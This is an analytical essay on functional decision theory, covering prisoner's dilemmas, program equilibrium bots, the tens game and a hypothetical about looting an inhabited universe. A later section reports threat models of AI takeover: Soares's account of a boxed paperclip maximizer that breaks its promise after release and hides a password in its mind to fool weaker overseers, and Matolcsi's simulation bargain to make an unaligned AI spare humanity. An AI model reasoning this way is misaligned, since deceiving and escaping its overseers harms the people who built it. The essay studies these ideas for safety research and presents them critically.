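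*q* is 1 when the other player is an exact copy. People never meet exact copies of themselves, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people copy software all the time, and that several people might have copies of the same program act for them. Such a program would need to know that the other player runs the same code and has received the same input.

It is harder to say what the theory recommends when the other agent is only a near copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two artificial agents produced by the same learning algorithm from similar training data. The twin in Soares and Levinstein's version of the dilemma runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and they think the two outputs should still vary together when she supposes that hers is different. But the amount of code two programs share is a poor guide to whether their outputs vary together. One program could be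 a copy of the other with a single extra line that makes it defect in prisoner's dilemmas. Two others might be written in different programming languages and still give the same answer to every problem. The agent needs to know whether a different output from her function *in this problem* would go with a different output from her twin's.

Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs a full theory of similarity between algorithms and that nobody has one. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, by an academic decision theorist, grants that FDT may be underdefined but maintains that we can build well-defined variants that do what FDT was meant to do.

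When the other player is human, the agent has to estimate *q* from what she knows of him. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that he reasons as she does, and a 50% chance that he cooperates if he doesn't. Cooperating is then worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. If she lowers the first figure to 30%, cooperating is worth 1.95 and defecting 2.4. General resemblance isn't enough to raise *q*. He might share her education, her tastes and most of her opinions and still be a causal decision theorist who always defects in one-off games, in which case she should defect too.

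With a stranger, *q* may be close to zero, and a statistical link between the players does not raise it. Soares and Levinstein say that an FDT agent should take both boxes if the predictor goes only by her blue eyes, just as she would with MacAskill's predictor who goes by nationality. Similarly, an FDT agent doesn't cooperate with a stranger just because people from the home town they share tend to make the same choice. An EDT agent who was unsure how cooperative the townspeople are might cooperate, because her doing so would be evidence that the stranger will too. Voters who wonder how many others think as they do have a similar problem.

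However, the predictor doesn't need to understand the agent. In one of Soares and Levinstein's examples, Death is coming for someone who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he always turns up in the city she chooses. He might simulate her, or he might just look her up in an appointment book. Soares and Levinstein count the book's entry as depending on her decision function if the book is a reliable guide to where she will be.

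Reliable predictions are not enough, since predictions based on eye colour could be just as reliable. A prediction based on her decision function would be "Aleppo" if the function returned "flee", but one based on her eye colour would not change, because her eyes would still be blue. So she needs to know why the predictions come true as well as how often. This can be hard to find out, because a book compiled from people's eye colours might have an equally good record.

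### What the other player's choice has to depend on

In all these cases, an FDT agent who wants only to maximise her own winnings cooperates only if the other player's choice depends on what she will do. It isn't enough that he is rational, or that he is cooperating.

Suppose a being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another. Omicron offers the agent either box or both, and truthfully tells her that both boxes would have been full whatever she chose. An FDT agent takes both, because Omicron didn't base the contents on a prediction of her choice. She would take only the million-dollar box in Newcomb's problem, which uses the same sums, because the predictor there would have left that box empty if it had predicted that she would take both.

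The equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma is a cooperate-rock, a player that cooperates whatever the other player does, like a rock with "cooperate" painted on it. An FDT agent who plays once against a cooperate-rock, with nobody else in the world to consider, defects and gets 5 instead of 3.

The payoffs are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so this need not be callous even if the rock is really a trusting person. Suppose instead that the payoffs measure only each player's own gain, and that the agent gives the other player's gain a weight *w* relative to her own. Cooperating with a trusting person is then worth 3 + 3*w* to her, and exploiting him is still worth 5, so she cooperates if *w* is above two thirds. At that level of concern she would do better by cooperating even with a defector, so for her the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent with the same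 values would also cooperate, so her cooperation doesn't depend on FDT.

For FDT to recommend cooperation, the agent's cooperation must also make the other player more likely to cooperate. A player who predicts her choice perfectly but always picks his own most profitable reply will defect whatever she does. An agent who applies FDT carelessly can mistake her own twin for this kind of player. If Alice and Bob are twins who decide in exactly the same way, then if Alice settles on cooperating, so does Bob. Alice makes the mistake if she reasons that Bob would foresee her cooperation and defect, and so decides to defect herself. She is then imagining a change in her own choice while assuming that Bob follows a different procedure, one that exploits cooperation.

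Recognising cooperators in general is also different from recognising whether a particular agent will cooperate. Suppose a shopkeeper gives credit to people with honest faces. Honest customers may look different from cheats on average, so this policy may do better than chance. But if a customer cares only about money, will never come back, and would have the same face whether or not she was going to pay, the shopkeeper's trust gives her no reason to pay.

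The driver in Parfit's desert is different because, in Technically Exists's version, he reads tiny movements of the hitchhiker's face. Whether she expects to pay depends on what her decision function would return in the city. Her expectation shows on her face, and he uses it to decide whether to give her a lift. An agent strong enough to loot an inhabited universe would likewise have reason to ask whether its inhabitants are more like the driver or the shopkeeper.

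### Rocks in a mixed population

An FDT agent may cooperate with a cooperate-rock after all if she might have met someone else. Suppose she plays once against a random opponent and can see what kind of player it is. A share *s* of the population are strict players, who cooperate only with someone who would cooperate both with them and with a cooperate-rock. The rest are rocks. With the same illustrative payoffs, her four possible policies do as follows:

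| Policy | Against a rock | Against a strict player | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect against everyone | 5 | 1 | 5 − 4s |
| Defect only against rocks | 5 | 0 | 5 − 5s |
| Defect only against strict players | 3 | 1 | 3 − 2s |

Anyone who exploits rocks should also defect against the strict players, since they will defect against her. Cooperating with everyone therefore earns more than exploiting the rocks when 3 > 5 − 4*s*, that is, when *s* is more than one half. If strict players are 90% of the population, cooperating with everyone earns 3 and exploiting the rocks earns 1.4.

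In that population she should cooperate even when she knows she is facing a rock. Her choice can't affect the rock, but the strict players she might have met would have responded to how she treats rocks. This follows from the updateless part of the theory, as does leaving $1,000 in a transparent box.

The example also shows why it can matter whether an agent chooses acts or policies. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's equation 4, she chooses her response to each kind of player while taking her response to the other kind as given. If she expects to defect against strict players, sparing the rocks lowers her average payoff from 5 − 4s to 3 − 2s. If she expects to exploit rocks, cooperating with strict players lowers it from 5 − 4s to 5 − 5s. So an agent who expects to defect everywhere has no reason to change, and earns 1.4 when she could have earned 3. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer,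 she chooses a whole policy, so she picks the best row of the table.

The proportion of players who are strict is the right measure of *s* only if every game has the same stakes. Suppose that 90% of players are strict but the stakes are 20 times higher in games with rocks. Cooperating with everyone then earns an average of 8.7 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60), and exploiting the rocks earns 10.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100). Weighted by stakes, strict players make up only 31% of the population, which is below the threshold.

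The same algebra appears in the usual explanation of why selfish people cooperate, which is that they will meet again. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the "grim trigger" strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Suppose each round counts a fraction γ as much as the one before. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating forever then gives a weighted average payoff of 3 and defecting forever gives 5 − 4γ, so cooperating is better when γ is above one half. A CDT agent accepts this argument because her defection causes the later punishment. In the mixed population, an FDT agent also takes account of punishment, though her choice doesn't cause it and she may never meet the opponents who carry it out.

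Whether there are enough strict players to matter is an empirical question. One argument for expecting many is that their rule is easy to apply, because it depends mainly on how someone treats a harmless third party. Ordinary people also seem to dislike anyone who takes advantage of the innocent. But a strict player gets 1 instead of 3 when he refuses to cooperate with someone who exploits rocks but would have cooperated with him. FDT agents exploit rocks unless strict players are already numerous, so a few strict players in a population of FDT agents would do badly.

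### Reading the other player's program

A player can make his choice depend on another's only if he has some way to find out what she will do. Game theorists have studied the clearest case, in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with its last $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3 units. Suppose that neither values cleaning up the other's town. If both clean up their own towns, each fund gets 30,000 units. If both spend on the climate, each gets 40,000. If only one spends on the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither fund can threaten to punish the other next year because they will have no money left.

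Now suppose that each fund submits a program, and the programs read each other before choosing. In a program equilibrium, neither fund gains by switching to a different program. Conitzer and Oesterheld credit the framework to Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004), and mention similar work from the 1980s. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both funds submit it, both cooperate. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fund that submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

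This solution is fragile because any difference between the programs prevents cooperation. The two funds might well have different code just because they care about different towns. It would be better for each program to check what the other will do. But if each starts by running the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

One solution relies on proof. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that Barasz and colleagues (2014) and Critch (2019) designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Technically Exists describes one of these, called FairBot. It isn't obvious that two FairBots would cooperate, since each seems to be waiting for the other, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they do:

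1. If there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, FairBot will find it and cooperate.
2. FairBot's own proof system can establish step 1, because that is simply how FairBot works.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of this claim, then the claim is true", it can also prove the claim itself.
4. So there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Each program finds it, and both cooperate.

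FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only truths. But it cooperates with a cooperate-rock, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A cooperate-rock fails this test, so PrudentBot exploits it. PrudentBot still cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot, even though FairBot's code is different. An FDT agent would want to behave like PrudentBot in a world without strict players.

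Caspar Oesterheld's program from 2019 uses simulation instead of proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two copies play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one program cooperates outright, which takes about 100 levels on average. Every program further up the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 5 in 1% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.04, while an opponent that cooperates gets 3. Two copies of this program are therefore also in equilibrium.

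These results show that players who can read each other have a selfish reason to cooperate even if they meet only once and aren't copies of each other, but they don't show that FDT is correct. A causal decision theorist choosing which program to submit could choose any of these programs, because her choice causes the other player to cooperate or defect. As Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, this approach relies on the designers being rational and leaves open how the program itself should reason. FDT is meant to answer that question. Under FDT, an agent should act like a well-chosen program even if nobody chose her and the other player has already read her.

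### The tens game

Being easy to predict can also be a disadvantage. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game that Slepnev described in 2011 and Soares and Fallenstein took up in 2015. A human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly and follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT.

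The human writes 9 because she reasons that the agent will discover this and give the most profitable reply, which is 1. She gets 9 and the agent gets 1, although it can predict her perfectly and she can only guess at its general character. This result is embarrassing for the theory because its defenders recommend it by pointing to how well its followers do.

A defender could point out that if the human was always going to write 9, like a rock with "9" written on it, then 1 is the best possible reply, and a CDT agent would write it too. But this doesn't cover the case that makes the game interesting, in which she writes 9 only *because* she expects the agent to give way. Her choice then depends on the agent's policy, and always giving way is a bad policy.

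A better reply is that the problem arises because the human knows the agent's policy, and any policy can be vulnerable to an opponent who knows it. Predicting her number and replying to it would be an excellent policy if she had no idea what the agent would do, but the agent needs a different one if she does. On this view, the agent lost only because it had too few policies to choose from. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver can gain by visibly removing her own steering wheel, and in rock-paper-scissors a player protects herself by choosing at random.

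Suppose, for example, that the agent matches a 5 with a 5 but gives way to demands of 6 to 9 only half the time. The other half of the time, and whenever the human writes 10, it writes 5 and neither player gets anything. A human who understands this can expect at most 4.5 from asking for more than half, so she writes 5 and the agent gets 5 instead of 1. The drawback is that against someone who writes 9 regardless, the agent now averages 0.5 instead of 1.

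As with the rocks, the best policy depends on the mix of opponents. Let *t* be the share of people who respond to the agent's policy, and suppose everyone else writes 9. An agent that always gives way gets 1 from everyone. An agent that resists half the time averages 5t + 0.5(1 − t), which is more than 1 if *t* is above one ninth. Like blackmail, a demand for 9 is worth making only if the other side is likely to give in.

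This reply repairs the agent's policy, but it doesn't explain how the agent would know to treat the human's number as dependent on that policy. Before it has decided anything, an agent that can simulate her perfectly can work out that she writes 9. The 9 then looks like a fixed fact, and the best reply to it is 1. The same difficulty arises in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can simulate the predictor. The agent works out what she has predicted, sees nothing left to influence, and takes both boxes. The predictor foresaw this by much simpler reasoning and left box B empty.

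In both games the agent would do better if it settled on a policy before running the simulation, or if its graph had an arrow from its decision function to the other player's choice. FDT recommends the right choice if someone supplies that arrow. But the agent's simulation seems to show that the arrow isn't there, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent should work out which arrows to draw.

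## Whether to loot a universe inhabited by another agent

The looting case comes from a LessWrong comment on a post that criticised FDT as too complex to model human behaviour. The commenter replied that FDT is meant to prescribe behaviour, and expected its prescriptions to resemble ethical ones, such as "Don't loot the other universe even if it's inhabited only by a paperclip optimizer". The comment gave no payoffs or argument, so assessing the verdict requires reconstructing both. FDT recommends restraint under some reconstructions and looting under others, depending on who could have looted whom.

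### A likely precursor

The closest earlier case is in Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which wants to use S to make paperclips. Each side gets one chance to seize extra S before the link between the dimensions collapses, but seizing it destroys part of the supply. The two sides have never met and never will again.

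| | The maximizer cooperates | The maximizer seizes |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity seizes | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Yudkowsky chose these numbers to make readers indignant. In the usual story about two prisoners, most people feel some sympathy for the other prisoner, so they don't really prefer to betray him. Hardly anyone minds if a paperclip maximizer goes without paperclips, and this one feels neither pleasure nor pain, so readers do want to seize S while the maximizer cooperates. But the maximizer cares as little about human lives, and both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual seizure. Yudkowsky ended by asking what people who pride themselves on cooperating would do. In the comments he added that he hadn't said he would defect.

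The commenter may have been adapting this story, but in it humanity and the maximizer compete for a substance they produce together, whereas a looter takes what someone else already has.

### If each side can loot the other

Suppose a human and a paperclip maximizer each have a universe and can loot the other's. They choose once, without communicating. If neither loots, each gets 10. If only one loots, the looter gets 15 and the victim gets 0. If both loot, they do so much damage that each gets only 4. The human's numbers measure whatever she cares about, and the maximizer's measure paperclips.

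This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a CDT agent loots. For an FDT agent, let *q* be the probability that the maximizer's choice depends on the same function as hers. If it doesn't, the maximizer leaves her universe alone with probability *r*, whatever she does. Then:

EU(leave) = 10q + 10r(1 − q)

EU(loot) = 4q + (1 − q)[15r + 4(1 − r)] = 4 + 11r(1 − q)

Leaving is better if 10q > 4 + r(1 − q), which rearranges to:

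q > (4 + r)/(10 + r)

The threshold is 0.40 if an unrelated maximizer would certainly loot and about 0.45 if it certainly would not. So if she thinks there is an even chance that the maximizer's choice depends on the same function as hers, she should leave its universe alone. With the payoffs in Yudkowsky's story, the same calculation gives a threshold of exactly 0.5, whatever the value of *r*.

The threshold rises if looting is more profitable. If a lone looter got 30 instead of 15, *q* would have to exceed 0.77 when *r* is 1, though still only 0.40 when *r* is 0.

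A human and a paperclip maximizer want different things, but they might still share a decision function if it is a general procedure that takes an agent's values as one of its inputs and works out what the agent should do. Because their positions mirror each other, this procedure would give both the same answer, either "leave" or "loot". Hofstadter (1985) says in *Sanity and Survival* that this requires each party to recognise that the dilemma is symmetric and that the others facing it are equally able to recognise this.

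Hofstadter was writing about people. A maximizer that can cross between universes is presumably a very good reasoner, but this alone doesn't make *q* high, because it might use causal decision theory. The two agents' positions might also not be symmetric. If one universe is a hundred times richer than the other, "both leave" may no longer be the obvious bargain, and two agents with the same procedure could still disagree about what is fair.

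### If only one side can loot

Now suppose only the human can loot. The maximizer can't retaliate, nobody else is watching, and the output of her decision function affects what she values only through her own act. Looting gets her 15 and leaving gets her 10, so an FDT agent who cares only about her own payoff loots. The maximizer is like a cooperate-rock. Looting reduces the combined payoff from 20 to 15, but she doesn't count the maximizer's loss of 10.

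Even if the maximizer can predict her perfectly, this makes no difference unless it can act on the prediction. If it could, it would be more like the driver in Parfit's desert. Suppose it can spoil its stores before she arrives, so that the trip leaves her with only 9, and does so if and only if it expects her to loot. Let *p* be the probability that it foresees looting if her function returns "loot", and assume it never suspects her wrongly. Looting is then worth 15 − 6*p*, which is less than the 10 she gets by staying away when *p* is above five sixths. So a weak inhabitant can give a strong looter a selfish reason to stay away.

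The word "loot" in the comment suggests that one side is much stronger, since people don't usually use it when the other side can do the same to them. If the commenter meant that, the verdict follows from FDT only with a further assumption about the looter's values or about who else might respond to her choice.

### If a coin decided who could loot

The verdict may be gentler if the human could have been the weaker side. Suppose a coin toss decided who could loot, with heads giving the power to the human and tails giving it to the maximizer. The coin landed heads, and the human knows it.

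Let *q* now be the probability that the maximizer's choice, if the coin had landed tails, would have come from the same function as hers. Otherwise it would have left her universe alone with probability *r*. By her beliefs before the toss:

EU(leave) = ½ × 10 + ½ × [10q + 10r(1 − q)]

EU(loot) = ½ × 15 + ½ × 10r(1 − q)

The terms with *r* cancel, so leaving is better if *q* is above one half. If *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, leaving is worth 9.5 and looting 8. By looting, she gains 5 if the coin lands heads but loses 10 if it lands tails and the maximizer reasons as she does. Before the toss, two selfish agents would have signed a contract not to loot.

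But they signed no contract, and half of each sum is about a branch that she knows isn't real. If she ignores that branch, she again compares 15 with 10, and she loots. FDT has her leave only because it is updateless. Being updateless isn't enough by itself, since an updateless causal theorist would loot here, just as she would defect against her twin.

It may also matter whether she chooses an act or a policy, as it did for the copies in the red and blue rooms. In a game from *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against her clone after chance has made one of them a guard and the other an inmate. If both cooperate, the guard gets 4 and the inmate 3. If both defect, the guard gets 0 and the inmate −1. Agents who follow equation 4 both defect, because each observes her own role and sets only the output for that observation. Agents who choose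 whole policies both cooperate, and each is 4 points better off.

The looter faces the same difficulty if her observation is "heads" and the maximizer's would have been "tails". If both observations amount to "the coin favoured me", there is only one output to set, and she leaves. An agent who chooses policies can compare "leave if the coin favours you" with "loot if the coin favours you", as rules for whichever side wins the toss, without deciding which description is right. She would do even better if the human looted on heads and the maximizer held back on tails, but she can't count on that, because a maximizer that reasons as she does would prefer the reverse.

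Real differences in power seldom come from a coin toss, and when they don't, it is less clear which earlier beliefs should count. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a being called Omega tells a paperclip maximizer that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so Omega has given it control of a universe that could produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a staples maximizer would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples maximizer now asks the paperclip maximizer to hand over control, because both would have agreed to swap universes before they knew the digit.

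If the paperclip maximizer once thought odd and even equally likely, swapping was worth 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips on average and not swapping was worth 5 × 10⁹. But the digit could never have been even, and the maximizer can check this. It should hand over control if it reasons from the beliefs it had before doing the arithmetic, and keep control if it reasons from the beliefs it had afterwards. A looter who tells herself that she might have been the weak one also has to choose which beliefs to reason from. If her advantage follows from the laws of physics, there may be no sensible set of beliefs under which it looked like luck.

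### The Mad Scientist problem

*The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* also uses a coin toss, here to decide which of two AIs will exist. Alice, a computer scientist, has written one AI that shares human values and another that maximises paperclips. They have the same algorithms, including the same decision procedure, and differ only in their goals. She tosses the coin and starts the friendly AI, which learns about the toss years later. The question is whether it should then make some paperclips for the sake of the maximiser that Alice never started.

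A commenter called cousin_it answered yes, as long as each AI would know the other's source code. The argument is that humanity would meet its most important needs first, so the first part of a universe is worth more to us than the last, and we might prefer a certain 40% of it to an even chance of all or nothing. The maximizer values every paperclip equally. So the friendly AI could turn 60% of its universe into paperclips, on the understanding that the maximizer would have given humanity 40% if the coin had landed the other way.

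Given its beliefs before the toss, the maximizer expects 60% of a universe with the deal and 50% without it. If humanity's utility is the square root of its share, its expected utility is √0.4, or about 0.63, with the deal and 0.5 with the coin toss alone, so both sides gain from the deal. Humanity would then accept any guaranteed share above 25%, and the maximizer would accept any deal that gives humanity less than 50%. They would still have to agree on one share between 25% and 50%, a difficulty that cousin_it sets aside.

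If humanity also valued every part of the universe equally, there would be no deal to make, since one side could gain only what the other lost. Looting is different because it destroys value, so two agents who both value every part equally can still gain by agreeing not to loot.

To enforce the deal, cousin_it uses a method like FairBot's. Each AI keeps its side of the deal if and only if it can prove, in fewer than a million steps, the sentence "the friendly AI keeps its side if and only if the maximizer does". When both follow this rule, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the proof exists, so both keep the deal. If one of them tries to cheat, the proof fails and neither keeps the deal.

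Another commenter objected that the friendly AI has no reason to cooperate, because a paperclip maximizer would treat it the same in every scenario. Someone replied that "paperclip maximizer" describes an agent's values, not its decision theory, so such an agent can keep bargains that get it more paperclips. The objector accepted this.

Another comment, which is harder to answer, suggests that the friendly AI's choice depends on whether it cares about people in the branch where the coin landed the other way. If it cares only about people who exist, it is giving up more than half of a real universe to help imaginary people, however well the enforcement works. Under FDT, it should count that branch anyway, but the two programs' ability to prove things about each other is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that unreal branches should count.

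### How much a stronger agent would leave

Soares thinks an agent that follows a theory like FDT takes everything it can, unless sparing others would get it more of what it wants. He strongly disagrees with the idea that such agents are naturally kind to one another. In his main example, he expects a paperclip maximizer to turn the humans who built it into paperclips, even though they hope it will leave them some of the universe because it is good at cooperating.

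Suppose the humans keep the maximizer in a box and offer to let it out in return for half the universe. When the time comes to hand over their half, it will consider whether they would have released it if it had been going to cheat. Perhaps they looked at its code, understood part of it, and guessed that it had a 50% chance of keeping the deal. That gave them a quarter of the universe on average, which seemed good enough. But they would also have released a traitor that looked the same to them, and the traitor would get the whole universe.

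Let *d* be the probability that the humans would have kept the maximizer in its box if it had been going to cheat, and *s* the share of the universe it has promised them. Keeping the promise is worth 1 − *s* to the maximizer and cheating is worth 1 − *d*, so it should keep the promise only if *d* is greater than *s*. If it promised half the universe, *d* must be above one half. Soares thinks that anyone who could read the maximizer's mind this well could build an AI that shared their values, and wouldn't need the bargain. He also suggests that the maximizer could cheat the humans and still be trustworthy to more capable partners, by hiding a password in its mind and cooperating only with those who could find it.

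The same inequality makes a small share seem easier to get. A star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so the maximizer should spare one if *d* is even slightly higher than that. Soares agrees that a star system would be easier to get than half the universe, but he still expects the maximizer not to spare one. A superintelligence that could study the humans in detail might become almost certain that they had been looking in the wrong place. It would need about as much evidence as the results of 80 coin tosses, which he thinks it could gather.

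Critics accept much of this but think Soares has mostly refuted the hope of a large share. One critic suggests that an AI with alien goals is somewhat likely to spend between a trillionth and a millionth of its resources on satisfying the people alive when it takes over, though it might still kill a great many of them in the process.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a way to compensate an AI for such a share. If humanity succeeds in building an AI that shares its values, its descendants could run many convincing simulations of civilisations like ours in which an AI has just taken over. They would give ten real planets to each simulated AI that left its humans alive and free on Earth. An AI that took over in the real world wouldn't know whether it was simulated. By sparing Earth, it would lose one planet if it was in the real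 world and gain ten if it was in a simulation. An AI that values planets equally should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is more than one in eleven.

Soares has replied that humanity's success or failure may already be nearly settled. If success depends on 75 lucky coin tosses, our successful counterparts are so rare that they couldn't trade for even one star for the rest of us. Matolcsi thinks the chance of success is much higher, and adds that the relevant starting point could be 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled.

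The AI doesn't need FDT to accept this offer. If it is in a simulation, sparing the humans *causes* the reward, so a CDT agent unsure whether it was in one would make the same calculation. The decision theory matters more for the humans who succeed. They would have to hand over the planets after learning that their own world was safe, like the agent who has won the coin toss. They would also give up several planets to save one elsewhere. Matolcsi concedes that this is a bad deal for someone who wants as much total happiness as possible. He would still accept it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

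None of this supports a rule against looting. The critics argue that a much stronger agent might not kill everyone, but the commenter concluded that such an agent should leave the other universe alone. If an agent took everything in an inhabited universe except one planet, most people would still say it had looted that universe.

### Similar agents in other universes

The one-sided case looks different if there are many other universes with agents in them. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* combines Hofstadter's superrationality with the idea from modern physics that we probably live in a very large universe or a multiverse. Oesterheld argues that if we care about what happens in distant civilisations, we can cooperate with some of their inhabitants without ever contacting them. By taking their values into account, we make it more likely that they take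 ours into account.

This could give the looter a reason to leave the maximizer alone even though the maximizer can't do anything for her. Somewhere else, a stronger agent may be deciding whether to loot a civilisation she cares about. If that agent's choice depends on the same function as hers, then supposing that she loots means supposing that the stronger agent loots too.

This argument changes if agents in other universes share her values and are also deciding whether to loot, because supposing that she holds back then means supposing that they do too. Among all the choices that depend on the same function as hers, including her own, let *L* be the number in which the looter shares her values and *V* the number in which the victim does. With the same payoffs as before, and if she cares equally about every universe, looting everywhere changes the total by 5*L* − 10*V*, so she should leave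 the maximizer alone only if *V* is more than half of *L*. She therefore has a good selfish reason for restraint if her values are common among the weak, but by this argument she should loot if they are found mainly among the strong.

The agent also has to care about other universes. The maximizer in Yudkowsky's story values only the paperclips in its own universe, so what distant agents do doesn't matter to it unless they can reach it. An FDT agent may also have fewer partners than an EDT agent, since a distant civilisation's choices could be good evidence about ours without both depending on the same function.

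One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* goes further, arguing that if agents across the universe can all gain by taking each other's values into account, there should be one best compromise between those values, and anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from trade. On this view, the commenter's own values are just one sample of those that exist, so they should have only a small influence on what the commenter does. The commenter tentatively guesses that the most cooperative acts are those that reduce suffering without setting back other values.

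This kind of compromise might do little for a paperclip maximizer. If very few agents care about paperclips, paperclips get very little weight, and a maximizer that feels nothing doesn't suffer when someone loots it. The compromise would protect it only if enough agents wanted a general rule against taking what others have, whatever those others value. Many weak agents might want such a rule. No one has yet measured how many such agents there are, or how often their reasoning is similar enough to ours.

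### Ethics through the utility function

The discussion so far assumes an agent who does not value the other's success for its own sake. The LessWrong poster replied to the commenter that decision theories take the agent's utility function as given, so any of them can recommend destruction to an agent who enjoys it. The poster agreed that FDT aims to secure the benefits of cooperation when these are greater. But if the agent has ethical values, they belong in her utility function, and she can then use the theory to decide how to act on them.

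In the one-sided case, she may leave the maximizer alone for reasons that don't depend on FDT. She does so if she gives its payoff more than half the weight of her own, just as an agent who cares enough about a trusting person won't exploit him. She also leaves it alone if she doesn't care about paperclips at all but finds being a thief worse than losing 5 points.

This answer shows that restraint can be rational, but not that anyone *should* care about a paperclip maximizer. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) that we should, up to a point. He thinks being nice partly means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. If aliens don't want you to kill them, that is a reason not to, even if their goals seem pointless to you and they could never do anything for you in return.

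One of Carlsmith's examples closely resembles the looting case. Someone wakes up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers and has the power to take it over. The inhabitants don't suffer, but they aren't very happy either, and they spend all their resources on paperclips. Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that she should mostly leave them alone. On this view, she might escape to another planet, but she shouldn't use their factories for something more enjoyable, even if she likes fun far more than paperclips.

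His reasons come largely from the liberal tradition of respecting boundaries, such as property and control over one's own body. In a liberal society, people don't seize their neighbours' gardens whenever they can think of a better use for them. Carlsmith separates taking what belongs to others from competing for what nobody owns yet. He thinks turning nearly all reachable galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, and he is willing to compete to prevent it. So "inhabited" is important in the commenter's rule. An agent who follows Carlsmith could race a paperclip maximizer to an empty universe and still refuse to loot the universe where the maximizer lives.

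Respecting boundaries is different from giving weight to the other agent's payoff. Suppose the human could make such good use of the maximizer's universe that looting it was worth 40 to her instead of 15. To leave it alone because of the maximizer's payoff, she would have to care three times as much about its paperclips as about her own goals. But if she believed the universe wasn't hers to take, she could refuse without caring about paperclips at all. She could include this belief in her utility function as a large penalty for taking what isn't hers, or treat it as a limit on how she may pursue her goals.

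Carlsmith is unusually open to the idea that a maximizer with no feelings can own things or have a claim on others. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness is clear enough to justify giving it so much moral importance, and he points out that aliens with a different concept might use theirs to exclude us. His best guess is that what matters is something like how sophisticated an agent is and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. He admits that this needs a lot more work.

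Carlsmith doesn't think every boundary is absolute. He accepts that stopping torture or genocide can justify crossing a border, and he rejects the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because some people's preferences are sadistic. He also mentions practical benefits of respecting boundaries, such as saving resources otherwise spent on conflict, but these usually depend on the two sides having roughly similar power, which a looter and her victim lack. His moral reasons still apply when the other side is helpless and no one will ever find out.

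## Objections to the prescription itself

An FDT agent who leaves a helpless universe alone because a coin could have landed the other way gives up a real benefit for the sake of an outcome she knows did not happen. In the cases so far, she has lost a profit or a cash payment. Critics argue that she could also lose her life this way, and that no rational agent would accept that loss.

### The bomb

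In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines the last person in the universe, who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated her to find out which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The person choosing has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

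CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent asks what her function should return on the input "there is a bomb in Left", because she takes the predictor to have been forecasting that output. Let D be how bad burning to death is for her, in dollars:

Expected cost of returning "Left" = D / 10²⁴

Expected cost of returning "Right" = $100

If the function returns "Right", the predictor almost certainly foresees it and plants the bomb, and the agent pays. If it returns "Left", the predictor almost certainly leaves the box empty, and the agent takes it for free. Left is therefore better unless D is above $10²⁶. Someone who values her life at $10 million should take Left even though she can see the bomb in it. This holds even if the predictor errs once in 200,000 cases, since the average cost is then only $50.

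Functional decision theory violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this. He adds that we could write a very similar principle for near-certainty, in case someone objects that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything.

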